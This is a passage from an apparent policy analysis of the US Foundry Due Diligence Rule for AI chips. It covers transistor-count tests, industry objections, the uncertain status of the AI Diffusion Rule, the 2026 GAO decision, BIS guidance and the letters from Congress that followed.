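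The start-up's plans for the package also matter, because the package's total transistor count must be below 30 billion. Two of its dies in one package would have 20 billion transistors and pass, but three would have exactly 30 billion and fail.

A third customer, also an unlisted Malaysian company, orders a single die with an estimated 50 billion transistors. That exceeds the limit of 30 billion, and the limit of 40 billion that will apply to packages without HBM from 2029, whichever company packages the die. If its contract allows, the foundry can analyze the design file to check whether the estimate is too high. Unless the count turns out to be below the applicable limit, the foundry needs a license, even if the chip only directs network traffic and has a negligible TPP. The exception for manufacturing does not apply, because the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

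If that designer were based in Japan, had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and agreed to the reporting, its datasheet could be enough to clear the same die. Red Flag 19 would not have applied to the die, because its threshold is more than 50 billion transistors.

### Why BIS chose facts that a foundry can measure

BIS preferred what it called "verifiable technical metrics" to closer checks of each chip's performance, because a foundry often lacks the means to make such checks. A foundry knows the node, and it can work out the transistor count with the OSAT, which knows what dies will go into the package. An unlisted designer therefore gains nothing by understating its chip's performance, as Sophgo may have done.

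The usual estimate also tends to be too high, so a foundry that gets a result below the limit can be confident that the true number is below it.

A transistor count is only a rough guide to AI performance. Some large chips do no AI work, and an efficient AI chip might stay under the limit of 30 billion transistors. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but the preamble contains no calculation to justify that figure.

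The transistor count also does not show who will receive the chip. The networking chips that Huawei is suspected of ordering through shell companies would pass if they had few enough transistors. Only the Entity List and the foundry's ordinary duty to follow up red flags could then stop the sale.

The rule still relies partly on trust. Approved and authorized designers supply their own figures, and a foundry that attests to a transistor count earns money from the order. The US government has vetted these companies or can easily identify them, and they would lose a good deal if it caught them lying. BIS also says that foundries must continue their technical and customer checks on both approved and authorized designers.

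### Objections from the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's main trade group, filed its objections on March 14, 2025. *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) calls for a broad review of whether past chip controls have worked. On the foundry provisions, it asks for exemptions and clarifications but does not challenge the presumption itself. BIS does not appear to have published a reply, and its April 2026 amendment to the presumption changed only the date for authorized designers.

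The association's broadest request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for AI training. But a customer could have many small dies combined in one package. The association partly anticipated this objection by offering to limit the exemption to chips that have neither HBM nor an equivalent, such as a connection for linking one die to another. That would make it harder to combine small dies, but the foundry would have to check the design for such connections, which BIS's simple count does not require.

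Chip designers often share a "multi-project wafer" to reduce the cost of prototypes, and each receives perhaps a few hundred dies. Foundries usually ship these unpackaged, as bare dies or whole wafers. A foundry that does not package the dies cannot use its own transistor count to overcome the presumption, so an unlisted designer must involve an approved OSAT even for a trial run. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to exempt these wafers or accept the foundry's count. Failing that, it suggested waiving the approved-OSAT requirement for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer on each run. A few hundred dies would be little use for a large AI system, so this request seems less risky than a general exemption for small chips. A front company could place repeated orders, but it would need thousands of them to match the nearly three million dies that reportedly reached Huawei.

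The association also asked BIS to exempt chips that a foundry makes to test its own processes, even if an OSAT packages and returns them. These chips have no outside customer who could divert them.

The association's most practical complaint is about timing. When an unlisted designer uses an approved OSAT, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafer. The OSAT has not yet received the dies, so it can only describe the planned product, and it needs technical details from the foundry to estimate the transistor count. The association wanted BIS to drop the attestation requirement for shipments to approved OSATs. BIS had foreseen that the foundry and the OSAT would need to exchange information, but the preamble does not address what happens if the designer changes the packaging plan after the foundry has shipped.

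Designers add non-working "dummy" transistors to fill empty areas of a die, which helps the foundry process the surface evenly and reduces defects. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exclude them from the transistor count because they add nothing to performance. The quick estimate from density and area does not distinguish them from working transistors. A foundry that uses the design file instead must count "both active and passive" transistors, in BIS's words, but it is unclear whether that includes dummies. For a chip close to the limit, counting them could determine whether the foundry needs a license.

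The association also wanted clearer rules for corporate groups, because the rule does not settle whether a subsidiary of an approved OSAT is itself approved. This matters most for packaging plants in China. A foundry that does its own packaging must do it outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but the provision for approved OSATs has no such condition. The association asked BIS to cover all subsidiaries, or at least to accept the parent company's attestation for a plant in a D:5 country. It argued that foreign competitors would otherwise take the business. The risk for BIS would be that a foundry relied on a company with a plant in China to vouch for the finished package, when the controls are meant to keep the chips out of China.

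## How the rule came into doubt, May 2025 to May 2026

The chip industry objected to details of the customer checks, but a more basic problem for the Foundry Due Diligence Rule arose in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. If a foundry cannot overcome the presumption, only a license requirement stops it from shipping the chip, and for most of the world that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule.

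### What the AI Diffusion Rule did

BIS published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Since late 2023, exporters had needed a license to send 3A090.a chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or anywhere to recipients headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement worldwide, so that in principle any shipment of such a chip, or of a server containing one, would need a license, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). The rule also contained the first US export controls on AI model weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its output, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

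Exceptions made the rule much milder for some countries than for others. Miller & Chevalier describe three tiers: the first was exempt from licensing, the second could expect approval, and the third, which included China, could expect refusal. The rule also capped second-tier countries' total stock of chips at the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Shipments of up to about 1,700 H100 equivalents did not count toward the cap.

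BIS justified the rule by the ways people might misuse advanced AI models, such as to help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons or to support cyberattacks. It also expected large benefits from the same models if vetted companies ran them securely, so it wanted to steer the chips toward those companies. BIS did not require exporters to comply until May 15, 2025, to give them time to study the rule and comment on it.

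### The announcement of May 13, 2025

The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before that date. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and burdened companies with new paperwork. It also argued that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and to issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date for either.

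In the announcement, BIS did not mention the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which was then four months old, or explain which license requirements would apply to 3A090.a chips until the replacement was ready. BIS's February 2025 correction had left the worldwide requirement as the only regional requirement for these chips in the control list, so exporters could not tell from the announcement whether BIS would return to the 2023 requirements or enforce nothing.

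It was unclear whether BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO later noticed that BIS had "announced" a rescission in the web version of the press release but "initiated" one in the PDF version. In January 2026, the Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the rescission, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. So from May 2025 the rule was still law, but BIS had promised not to apply it.

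### Why the foundry rule seemed to lose its force

The argument that the announcement had also disabled the foundry rule has five steps:

1. A company may ship goods under US jurisdiction without a license unless the regulations "affirmatively state" that it needs one. This principle opens *Part 736* of the regulations.
2. The presumption contains no license requirement of its own. It only makes a foundry comply with whatever license requirements apply to 3A090.a.
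3. The requirement that covers every destination is in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the regulations. BIS itself attributed it to the AI Diffusion Rule in the preamble to the foundry rule.
4. BIS has said that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
5. A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption may therefore face no enforceable license requirement for most destinations.

In her July 2026 letter for the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren wrote that the foundry rule "does not itself require export licenses" and that the administration had "inadvertently" removed the requirement that made it effective. CSIS had described the foundry rule as a supplement to the AI Diffusion Rule, and Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had fueled uncertainty about the foundry rule.

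If the argument is right, the damage extends to the vetting forms and quarterly reports. A chip designer in Japan agrees to supply information for these reports in return for authorized status. If the foundry could ship to Japan without a license, the designer would gain little by agreeing. BIS would then stop getting regular information about these customers, even though it never suspended the foundry rule's reporting provisions.

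Under this argument, the presumption would still have some effect. If the 2023 requirements still applied, a foundry would need a license to send a presumed 3A090.a chip to China or to a company headquartered there. Warren therefore overstated the problem when she wrote that the United States was back in "the very circumstances" that had let Huawei obtain its chips. Sophgo was an openly Chinese company. If it had placed the same order in late 2025, the foundry could not have relied on its performance figures, and a die with too many transistors would have needed a license on either view of the worldwide requirement. The gap would be for designers that are based outside China and conceal a Chinese owner.

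### The case that the requirement survived

Miller & Chevalier's mid-2026 review says that the foundry rule, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, remains in effect, but it says this in a single bracketed sentence and does not discuss the worldwide requirement. BIS's own documents are better evidence for this reading.

In the preamble to the foundry rule, BIS wrote that "this IFR [interim final rule] imposes a broader license requirement" on foundries and OSATs. It explained that section 742.6 "works in conjunction with" the presumption to cover shipments anywhere in the world. On this account, the foundry rule classified chips and also applied the worldwide requirement specifically to foundries and OSATs, and BIS could decline to enforce that requirement against everyone else without releasing the foundries and OSATs from it.

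The compliance dates support the same conclusion. Foundries had been subject to the worldwide requirement since January 31, a date BIS called "consistent with the January 16 IFR". Other exporters of 3A090.a chips still had to meet only the narrower requirements. Yet in that announcement BIS said the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance requirements were "set to come into effect on May 15, 2025". Read narrowly, the announcement canceled obligations that had not yet begun and left the foundries' existing obligation in place.

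The license table in entry 3A090, as BIS corrected it in February 2025, also applies the requirement to "any destination worldwide". That correction was part of the foundry rulemaking, so a lawyer for BIS could argue that the foundry rule has its own worldwide requirement. This argument is weaker than the one from the dates, because the table refers to section 742.6 and BIS said it was correcting the table to match what that section "already states".

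BIS also kept running the system. In April 2026 it extended the status of authorized designers, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought foundries could ship to those designers without a license anyway. Foundries also seem to have thought the rule still applied. Moolenaar wrote in August 2026 that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and the others had followed the rule since it took effect, though only BIS and the companies can check this against the unpublished reports.

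Judging by the text and BIS's conduct, the requirement probably still applied to foundries. But a company accused of breaking it would have a credible defense, because the head of BIS had publicly ordered his staff not to enforce the rule that created section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) in its current form, and BIS had made no exception for foundries.

The license exception for manufacturing also came from the AI Diffusion Rule. If the worldwide requirement survived but the exception did not, a foundry would need a license to send even an approved designer's AI chips to a packaging plant abroad. BIS is very unlikely to have intended that. The exception remained in the regulations, and it made sense to treat both as surviving.

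People also disagreed about whether the 2023 requirements were still in force. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argued in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that the department had created a loophole by failing to clarify whether exporters still needed a license to sell to Chinese companies abroad. The news outlet NTD likewise reported in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* that the administration had left a loophole open for a year. Miller & Chevalier take the view, which BIS adopted in its guidance of May 31, 2026, that the informal rescission left the earlier requirements in place. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Bloomberg reported that administration officials disagreed among themselves about whether there had ever been a gap.

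BIS's view is legally defensible. A worldwide requirement includes the narrower one, so BIS could keep enforcing the current text wherever the 2023 requirements had applied and not enforce it elsewhere. But it did not tell exporters this publicly until a year after the announcement. FDD points to a surge in chip orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate. A boom in data center construction there could explain much of the surge, so the surge is weak evidence of how many companies took advantage of the confusion.

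### One order from Singapore

Suppose that in late 2025 a new design company in Singapore orders 50,000 dies from a foundry in Taiwan. The design company's corporate records show local shareholders, but its real parent is in Shenzhen. It declares a TPP of 1,500, which would put the chip below the thresholds in both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, but the true figure is 6,000. Each die has an estimated 45 billion transistors, and the company wants the dies delivered unpackaged to a warehouse in Singapore.

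The company is not an approved designer, it cannot be an authorized one because Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5, and its die has too many transistors to pass the transistor test. The foundry therefore has to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a.

If the worldwide requirement survived for foundries, the foundry needs a license to deliver the dies to Singapore, and BIS can ask who owns the customer before anything ships. If the foundry ships without one, it has broken the rule even if it honestly believed the customer was Singaporean. BIS could prove the violation without finding the parent in Shenzhen. It would need to show how the foundry made the chip and where it sent the dies, and that the foundry had neither overcome the presumption nor obtained a license.

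If only the 2023 requirements were in force, the foundry would, on the paperwork, need no license for the same order, even though it would have to presume that the die is a restricted AI chip. The customer appears to have its headquarters in Singapore, which was outside the country groups those requirements covered. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS had to add Singapore by name in November 2026. The customer could have declared the true TPP of 6,000 and still received the dies, as long as it lied about its owner.

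The order did need a license, because the real parent is in China. As Warren notes in her letter for the Senate Banking Committee, Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. But a penalty case against the foundry would depend largely on what it knew, or had reason to know, about who owned the customer. If the company records were in order and the payments came from a Singapore bank, BIS would have little evidence for such a case.

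Suppose instead that a Shenzhen company paid the invoices and the customer's engineers used that company's email addresses. The foundry would be in much the same position as Cadence, the design software company that dealt with an alias of a Chinese military university. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS alleged that Cadence had "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further diligence". Some of Cadence's staff had linked the alias to the university before the company made further exports to an associated customer. If a foundry's sales staff had noticed the Shenzhen payments, the foundry could not easily plead ignorance on the grounds that its export lawyers had not noticed them.

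If the parent were Huawei, the separate restriction on supplying Huawei would also apply, but liability would again depend on what the foundry knew. The worldwide requirement matters most against a front company that gives the foundry no cause for suspicion, because the foundry still has to stop and apply for a license.

### The replacement that BIS withdrew

In early 2026 BIS came close to issuing a new rule that could have ended the uncertainty. On February 26 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews important regulations before agencies publish them. On March 13 the office announced that BIS had withdrawn the rule. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported no known reason for the withdrawal and predicted that BIS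 would soon submit a revised version.

The draft never became public, so how it would have treated foundries is unknown. In the spring 2025 regulatory agenda's entry for this rule, which Chemical Facility Security News quotes, BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and put a more streamlined system in its place. A partial rescission could have kept the worldwide requirement for foundries while removing it for everyone else. But BIS could also have removed the requirement entirely, and the presumption would then have had no effect in much of the world unless BIS wrote a new requirement.

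By mid-2026, BIS planned to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule before the fiscal year ended on September 30, according to Miller & Chevalier. It did not do so until November.

### The GAO decision of May 12, 2026

Meanwhile, Warren had challenged the non-enforcement announcement by asking GAO in November 2025 whether it counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it. BIS regarded the announcement as a press release, so it had sent Congress nothing.

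In its reply to GAO, the Commerce Department argued that the press release was only the first step toward a new regulation. It relied on a test that a federal appeals court uses to decide whether an agency's action is final. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule. It agreed that the planned rescission was unfinished and so not yet open to review. But the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was complete. BIS had not asked for comments on it or issued it as a draft, and it needed no further step to take effect.

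The department also argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures unless they substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. The department cited two earlier decisions in which GAO had found immigration policies exempt because they left migrants' rights and obligations under immigration law unchanged. One policy was a Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, and the other ended a program that sent migrants back to Mexico to await their hearings.

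GAO considered the BIS case different because BIS had set aside the rule that created the obligations. It found a closer match in its January 2026 decision on the federal credit union regulator, which had used a press statement to drop a requirement that some credit unions report their overdraft fee income. The Commerce Department had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, and that the department had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

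GAO confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect", so section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) was still binding law. But GAO also described that section's chip license requirement as suspended by BIS in practice. It did not discuss the Foundry Due Diligence Rule or consider whether the section might still apply to foundries after BIS had stopped applying it to other exporters.

The decision had little immediate effect on enforcement. GAO cannot order BIS to enforce a rule, and BIS had neither submitted the policy to Congress nor indicated that it would, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If BIS did submit it, Congress could pass a resolution disapproving it, but the resolution would take effect only if President Trump signed it or Congress overrode his veto.

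The decision mattered more for companies' legal risk. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. A foundry that shipped without a license in June 2025 could face a case until June 2030, during the next president's term. The firm also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to deal in goods that they know were exported illegally. A packaging company or server maker could therefore be liable for handling dies that it knew a foundry had exported illegally. In their defense, companies could say that they had relied on BIS's public promise, which Pillsbury considered at least arguable.

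Misreading the export regulations can be expensive. In February 2026, Applied Materials, a US maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, the maximum penalty the law allows, over unlicensed shipments from South Korea. Miller & Chevalier report that its compliance staff had used a test from import law that does not exist in the export regulations. A foundry that dropped its customer checks would have a better defense, because Applied Materials had no official promise of non-enforcement to rely on. But that defense would still depend on BIS, and any later administration, reading the May 2025 announcement as broadly as the foundry had, whereas keeping the checks risked only some delay and a few lost orders.

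## BIS guidance and the first demands from Congress, May to July 2026

On May 31, 2026, nineteen days after GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still law, BIS told exporters which part of it they had to obey. The guidance covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and did not mention foundries. Over the next seven weeks, three senators and a member of the House pressed BIS about chips that foundries might be making for hidden Chinese buyers.

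### The guidance of May 31

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to any company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is based there. This applies even if the subsidiary receiving the chips is located elsewhere.

Exporters had doubted this because BIS had moved the requirement. It began in November 2023 as a control on certain buyers, in section 744.23 of the regulations. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, from that section to the new worldwide requirement in section 742.6. BIS now explained that the older requirement still applied despite the non-enforcement announcement because it "predates the AI Diffusion Rule".

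The guidance was more lenient about chips that Chinese-owned companies might already have. BIS let "bona fide" data center operators, a term it did not define, continue to use, store, service and dispose of their chips until further notice, as long as they otherwise followed the regulations. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, reads this as covering chips that arrived without a valid license. Without the allowance, an operator that knew its chips had arrived that way could have broken General Prohibition 10, the ban on dealing in illegally exported goods, just by running them.

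BIS offered the sellers no such relief. It pointed them to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, in which a company reports its own violations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, says this may mean that BIS expects exporters to review their past sales.

Nobody has published a reliable count of those sales. A Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), cited one chip industry source who put the exports at hundreds of thousands of chips without explaining the figure. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were worried about purchases of Blackwell processors, one of Nvidia's most advanced lines. Chris McGuire, a technology expert and former State Department official, wrote on social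 media that Chinese companies had been buying them "very likely at scale".

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies saw the guidance as an admission that American firms had made such sales. The allowance for data centers does suggest that BIS thought some Chinese-owned operators had the chips, but it doesn't indicate how many. BIS never conceded that the sales had been legal.

### Orders that the guidance left out

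BIS confirmed the license requirement only for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It said it was still not enforcing the "destination-based license requirements" in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) for other buyers. The foundry rule's presumption applies worldwide because of that same paragraph.

Suppose a Malaysian designer that is neither approved nor authorized orders a chip from a foundry in Taiwan, and the foundry must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a. The table compares what the foundry would have to do under the guidance with what it would have to do if BIS also enforced the worldwide requirement against foundries.

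| Who owns the designer | Under the May 31 guidance | With the worldwide requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company, openly | Get a license | Get a license |
| A Chinese company, secretly | Get a license, but the foundry may not know that it needs one | Get a license, whatever the foundry knows about the owner |
| Malaysian investors | Ship without a license | Get a license |

The requirement catches hidden Chinese owners because it applies worldwide, which means it also burdens honest Malaysian owners. The foundry may be unable to tell the two apart from the paperwork.

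The reasoning in the guidance also weakened the case that the worldwide requirement had survived for foundries. BIS kept the 2023 requirement in force because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The worldwide requirement for foundries is not older, so a foundry that wanted to drop its checks could have cited the guidance in its defense.

The wording is weak evidence, though, because read literally it would also waive the license that a European company's data center inside China has needed since 2022. BIS is very unlikely to have meant that. It was answering a question about Chinese-owned companies in places that the earlier controls had not covered, and its drafters do not seem to have been thinking about foundries.

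The guidance gave foundries a reason to look into who owns their customers. Greenberg Traurig advised exporters to identify a customer's parent and its headquarters before shipping, and Crowell & Moring recommended tracing the ultimate beneficial owners. These precautions are sensible, but each company decides how far to take them, and front companies are set up to hide their owners from this kind of search.

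### The June letter, the renamed file and the dropped guidance

In April 2026, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) described a House bill by Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, that would require a review of the foundry rule. But the first reactions to the May guidance were about finished chips. On June 1, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about sales to Chinese companies' overseas units, as Alper (2026) reported in *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump*.

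McGuire told Reuters that the guidance still left an opening because it put no due diligence duty on TSMC and competing foundries, according to the market research firm TrendForce. FDD made a similar complaint on June 2. Foundries already had such duties under the January 2025 rule, and BIS had never suspended them, but BIS did not state in the guidance that it would enforce the license requirement behind those duties.

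On June 8, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026), they asked BIS to directly address custom-chip orders by Chinese firms' subsidiaries. The senators argued that the gap would "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to computing power, and that controls "offer no meaningful protection" if a buyer can get around them by placing an order with a foundry. BIS and TSMC did not immediately comment.

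The request, as Reuters describes it, was slightly misdirected, because the May guidance already required a license for a subsidiary's AI chips, custom or not, if its Chinese parent was known. BIS could have answered the senators by repeating what it had said a week earlier, without addressing the front companies that worried McGuire.

On June 17, BIS added to the guidance with *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which contains only one question. The question was about ".z" items, which are products listed elsewhere in the control list that contain restricted chips, and not about foundries. BIS answered that the guidance also covers these items.

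In her July letter for the Senate Banking Committee, Warren pointed out that BIS had first posted the answers in a file whose name began with "fdd-faqs" and had later changed the name to "May-31-FAQ" without explanation. She linked to a copy archived on June 20 under the old name. "Fdd" presumably stood for "foundry due diligence". BIS may have prepared answers about the foundry rule and then published something else, or a clerk may have reused an old file name.

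A news report makes the first explanation more plausible. Warren's letter cites a June 23 Politico Pro story by Ari Hawkins, headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". She quotes its warning that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number of high-end semiconductors to reach Beijing", though the quotation identifies no particular diversion. Her letter does not describe the dropped guidance or explain why the department dropped it. The guidance might only have confirmed the worldwide requirement, or it might have added new checks, as the word "tighter" suggests. BIS was also planning to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of September, so it may have preferred to deal with foundries then.

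### Kessler's testimony on July 14

When Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee to defend his agency's budget, Representative Young Kim, a California Republican, described Chinese companies that hide behind shell companies and hire TSMC to make their chips. Kessler replied that it "would absolutely be a violation" for a foundry to supply advanced AI chips to a front company for a firm in a D:5 country, according to Wang and LaMattina in *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*.

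Kessler was right, but his answer did not depend on the worldwide requirement, because the 2023 requirement already covers any buyer with a Chinese parent, hidden or not. The dispute was over what a foundry must do when it cannot tell whether its customer is a front company, and Kessler did not say. The summary from the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026) confused the issue further by referring to Chinese companies obtaining "U.S.-designed" chips through "overseas foundry subsidiaries". In the Huawei case, the dies were for Huawei's own processor, and TSMC was an outside supplier.

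Kessler's written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), argues for deterrence but does not mention the foundry rule. Kessler said that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that by mid-July the agency had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. He also cited the indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia, but none of the cases he named was against a foundry.

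Together with the May guidance, this amounts to a coherent position: selling AI chips to a Chinese front company is illegal, the penalties are now large enough to matter to companies, and honest designers in friendly countries should not have to wait for a license. A foundry facing a possible $1 billion penalty over Sophgo already has a strong reason to check its customers. Even Moolenaar, who wanted BIS to go further, believed that the foundries had complied with the rule.

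This position is weak because someone has to discover the violation. Kessler told the committee that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS had 299 enforcement positions and 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. He asked for 669 and 65, and said the unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger". In the Sophgo case, a private research firm found the TSMC die only after the die had reached a Huawei product. A license requirement would involve BIS before the chips shipped.

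Licensing also takes staff: BIS had estimated that the foundry rule would bring in 375 more applications a year, and Kessler was asking for 38 new positions for engineers and other specialists to support enforcement with technical assessments and licensing decisions. Still, if foundries were already following the rule, confirming it would have added little to anyone's workload, so BIS's silence is hard to justify by the work involved.

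Another committee member, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga, pressed Kessler on the part of the May guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips, according to the political news service Legis1. FDD had gone further, calling on the department to start cutting off Chinese firms' access to chips they had obtained unlawfully and on Congress to investigate how many such chips there were.

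Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the department for adding no Chinese companies to the Entity List since the previous October. Wang and LaMattina describe this as the longest gap in more than a decade. The gap also matters for foundries, because when BIS discovers a front company, listing it by name is the simplest way to warn every foundry at once.

### Warren's demand for records

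Warren's letter to Kessler is dated July 17, three days after the hearing, though Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee announced it as sent on July 23 in *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). She argued that the foundry rule could not work unless BIS enforced the worldwide license requirement behind it, and that BIS had passed up chances on May 31 and June 17 to say it was doing so. Kessler, she wrote, had also "failed to confirm" this at the hearing.

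She demanded six sets of records by August 7. The first five cover the period since the non-enforcement announcement of May 13, 2025:

1. Anything BIS had written to companies about whether they needed licenses to ship advanced AI chips to firms with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country, Hong Kong or Macau. This includes "is-informed" letters, which BIS uses to impose a license requirement on an individual company.
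2. Anything it had written to foundries or OSATs about whether they needed licenses for advanced logic chips under the foundry rule.
3. License records for those chips, including applications, supporting documents, decisions and any conditions that BIS attached.
4. Anything it had written to a company or its representative about whether the foundry rule's license requirements were still in effect.
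5. The foundries' quarterly reports and their vetting forms for authorized designers.
6. Every version of the June 17 file, including drafts, and any assessment of whether the May 2025 decision had affected the foundry rule's license requirements.

The license records could do the most to settle the legal dispute. If foundries kept applying for licenses to ship presumed AI chips to places like Singapore, they evidently believed that the worldwide requirement had survived. BIS evidently disagreed if it returned those applications as unnecessary. The fourth set would show whether BIS had privately given individual companies an answer it would not give in public.

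Warren based her demand on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the department to hand over "any information obtained at any time" under the export regulations if the chairman or ranking minority member of a relevant committee asks for it. She is the ranking minority member of the Senate Banking Committee, so she could make the demand without Republican support. The passage she quotes does not mention a penalty for refusing.

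It also doesn't clearly cover everything on her list. Companies gave BIS the license applications, quarterly reports and vetting forms, so the agency plainly "obtained" them under the regulations. BIS wrote the draft answers and any internal assessments, and Commerce could argue that these fall outside the provision. BIS's letters to companies fall somewhere in between. The draft answers are also the records most likely to explain why Commerce dropped the guidance for chipmakers.

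BIS does not appear to have answered Warren publicly. It may have replied in private, since the records would contain confidential details about foundries' customers, but the Commerce Department also did not respond when Alper asked for comment on the foundry rule in August. On August 6, the day before Warren's deadline, Moolenaar was still asking BIS to confirm that the rule applied.

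## Moolenaar's letter of August 6, 2026

Moolenaar addressed his letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who in July had received Warren's demand for records. Moolenaar wanted BIS to say publicly that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule was still in effect, and he asked for a private briefing for his staff.

### The chairman and his committee

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has chaired the House Select Committee on China since April 2024. *H. Res. 11* (2023), which created the committee, authorized it only to investigate and recommend policy. The committee cannot act on bills, so a bill on the foundry rule would have to go through another committee, such as Foreign Affairs.

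In other respects it has much the same powers as a standing House committee. It can hold public hearings and issue subpoenas for testimony and documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). Under the House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee*, the chair can issue a subpoena without a vote. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that only the full House can authorize enforcement of a subpoena.

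The committee has rarely used this power. Martina, in *U.S. lawmakers subpoena China telecom giants over security concerns*, called it "seldom exercised" when the committee's leaders used it against three Chinese telecom companies in April 2025. That July, Moolenaar subpoenaed the heads of JPMorgan and Bank of America over their banks' roles in a Chinese battery maker's share offering (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Subpoenas Wall Street's Dimon, Moynihan for Backing Chinese Military Tech Giant*, 2025).

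Moolenaar's August letter made a request and neither included nor threatened a subpoena. Only he signed it, although the committee has 11 Democrats and 12 Republicans, according to the encyclopedia article *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*. A dispute over a subpoena might have outlasted the committee, which the House re-established only for the Congress that ends in January 2027.

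Moolenaar did not invoke the statute that Warren had used, which covers only committees "of appropriate jurisdiction". His committee cannot handle legislation, so whether it qualifies is debatable, though its founding resolution treats it as a House committee "for all purposes of law or rule".

### The argument of the letter

Writing for the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar first thanked Kessler for the recent guidance on buyers based in Macau or a D:5 country, which he called "a critical step" in keeping high-end US chips from the Chinese Communist Party. He then turned to the task of making sure that chipmakers check their customers, which he saw as unfinished.

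Moolenaar approved of the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, because he thought the rule had threatened American companies' ability to sell AI technology to allies and partners. But he complained that the announcement of that decision had left it unclear whether a foundry such as TSMC could send unpackaged advanced dies to "non-approved designers located outside of China" without the checks in the foundry rule.

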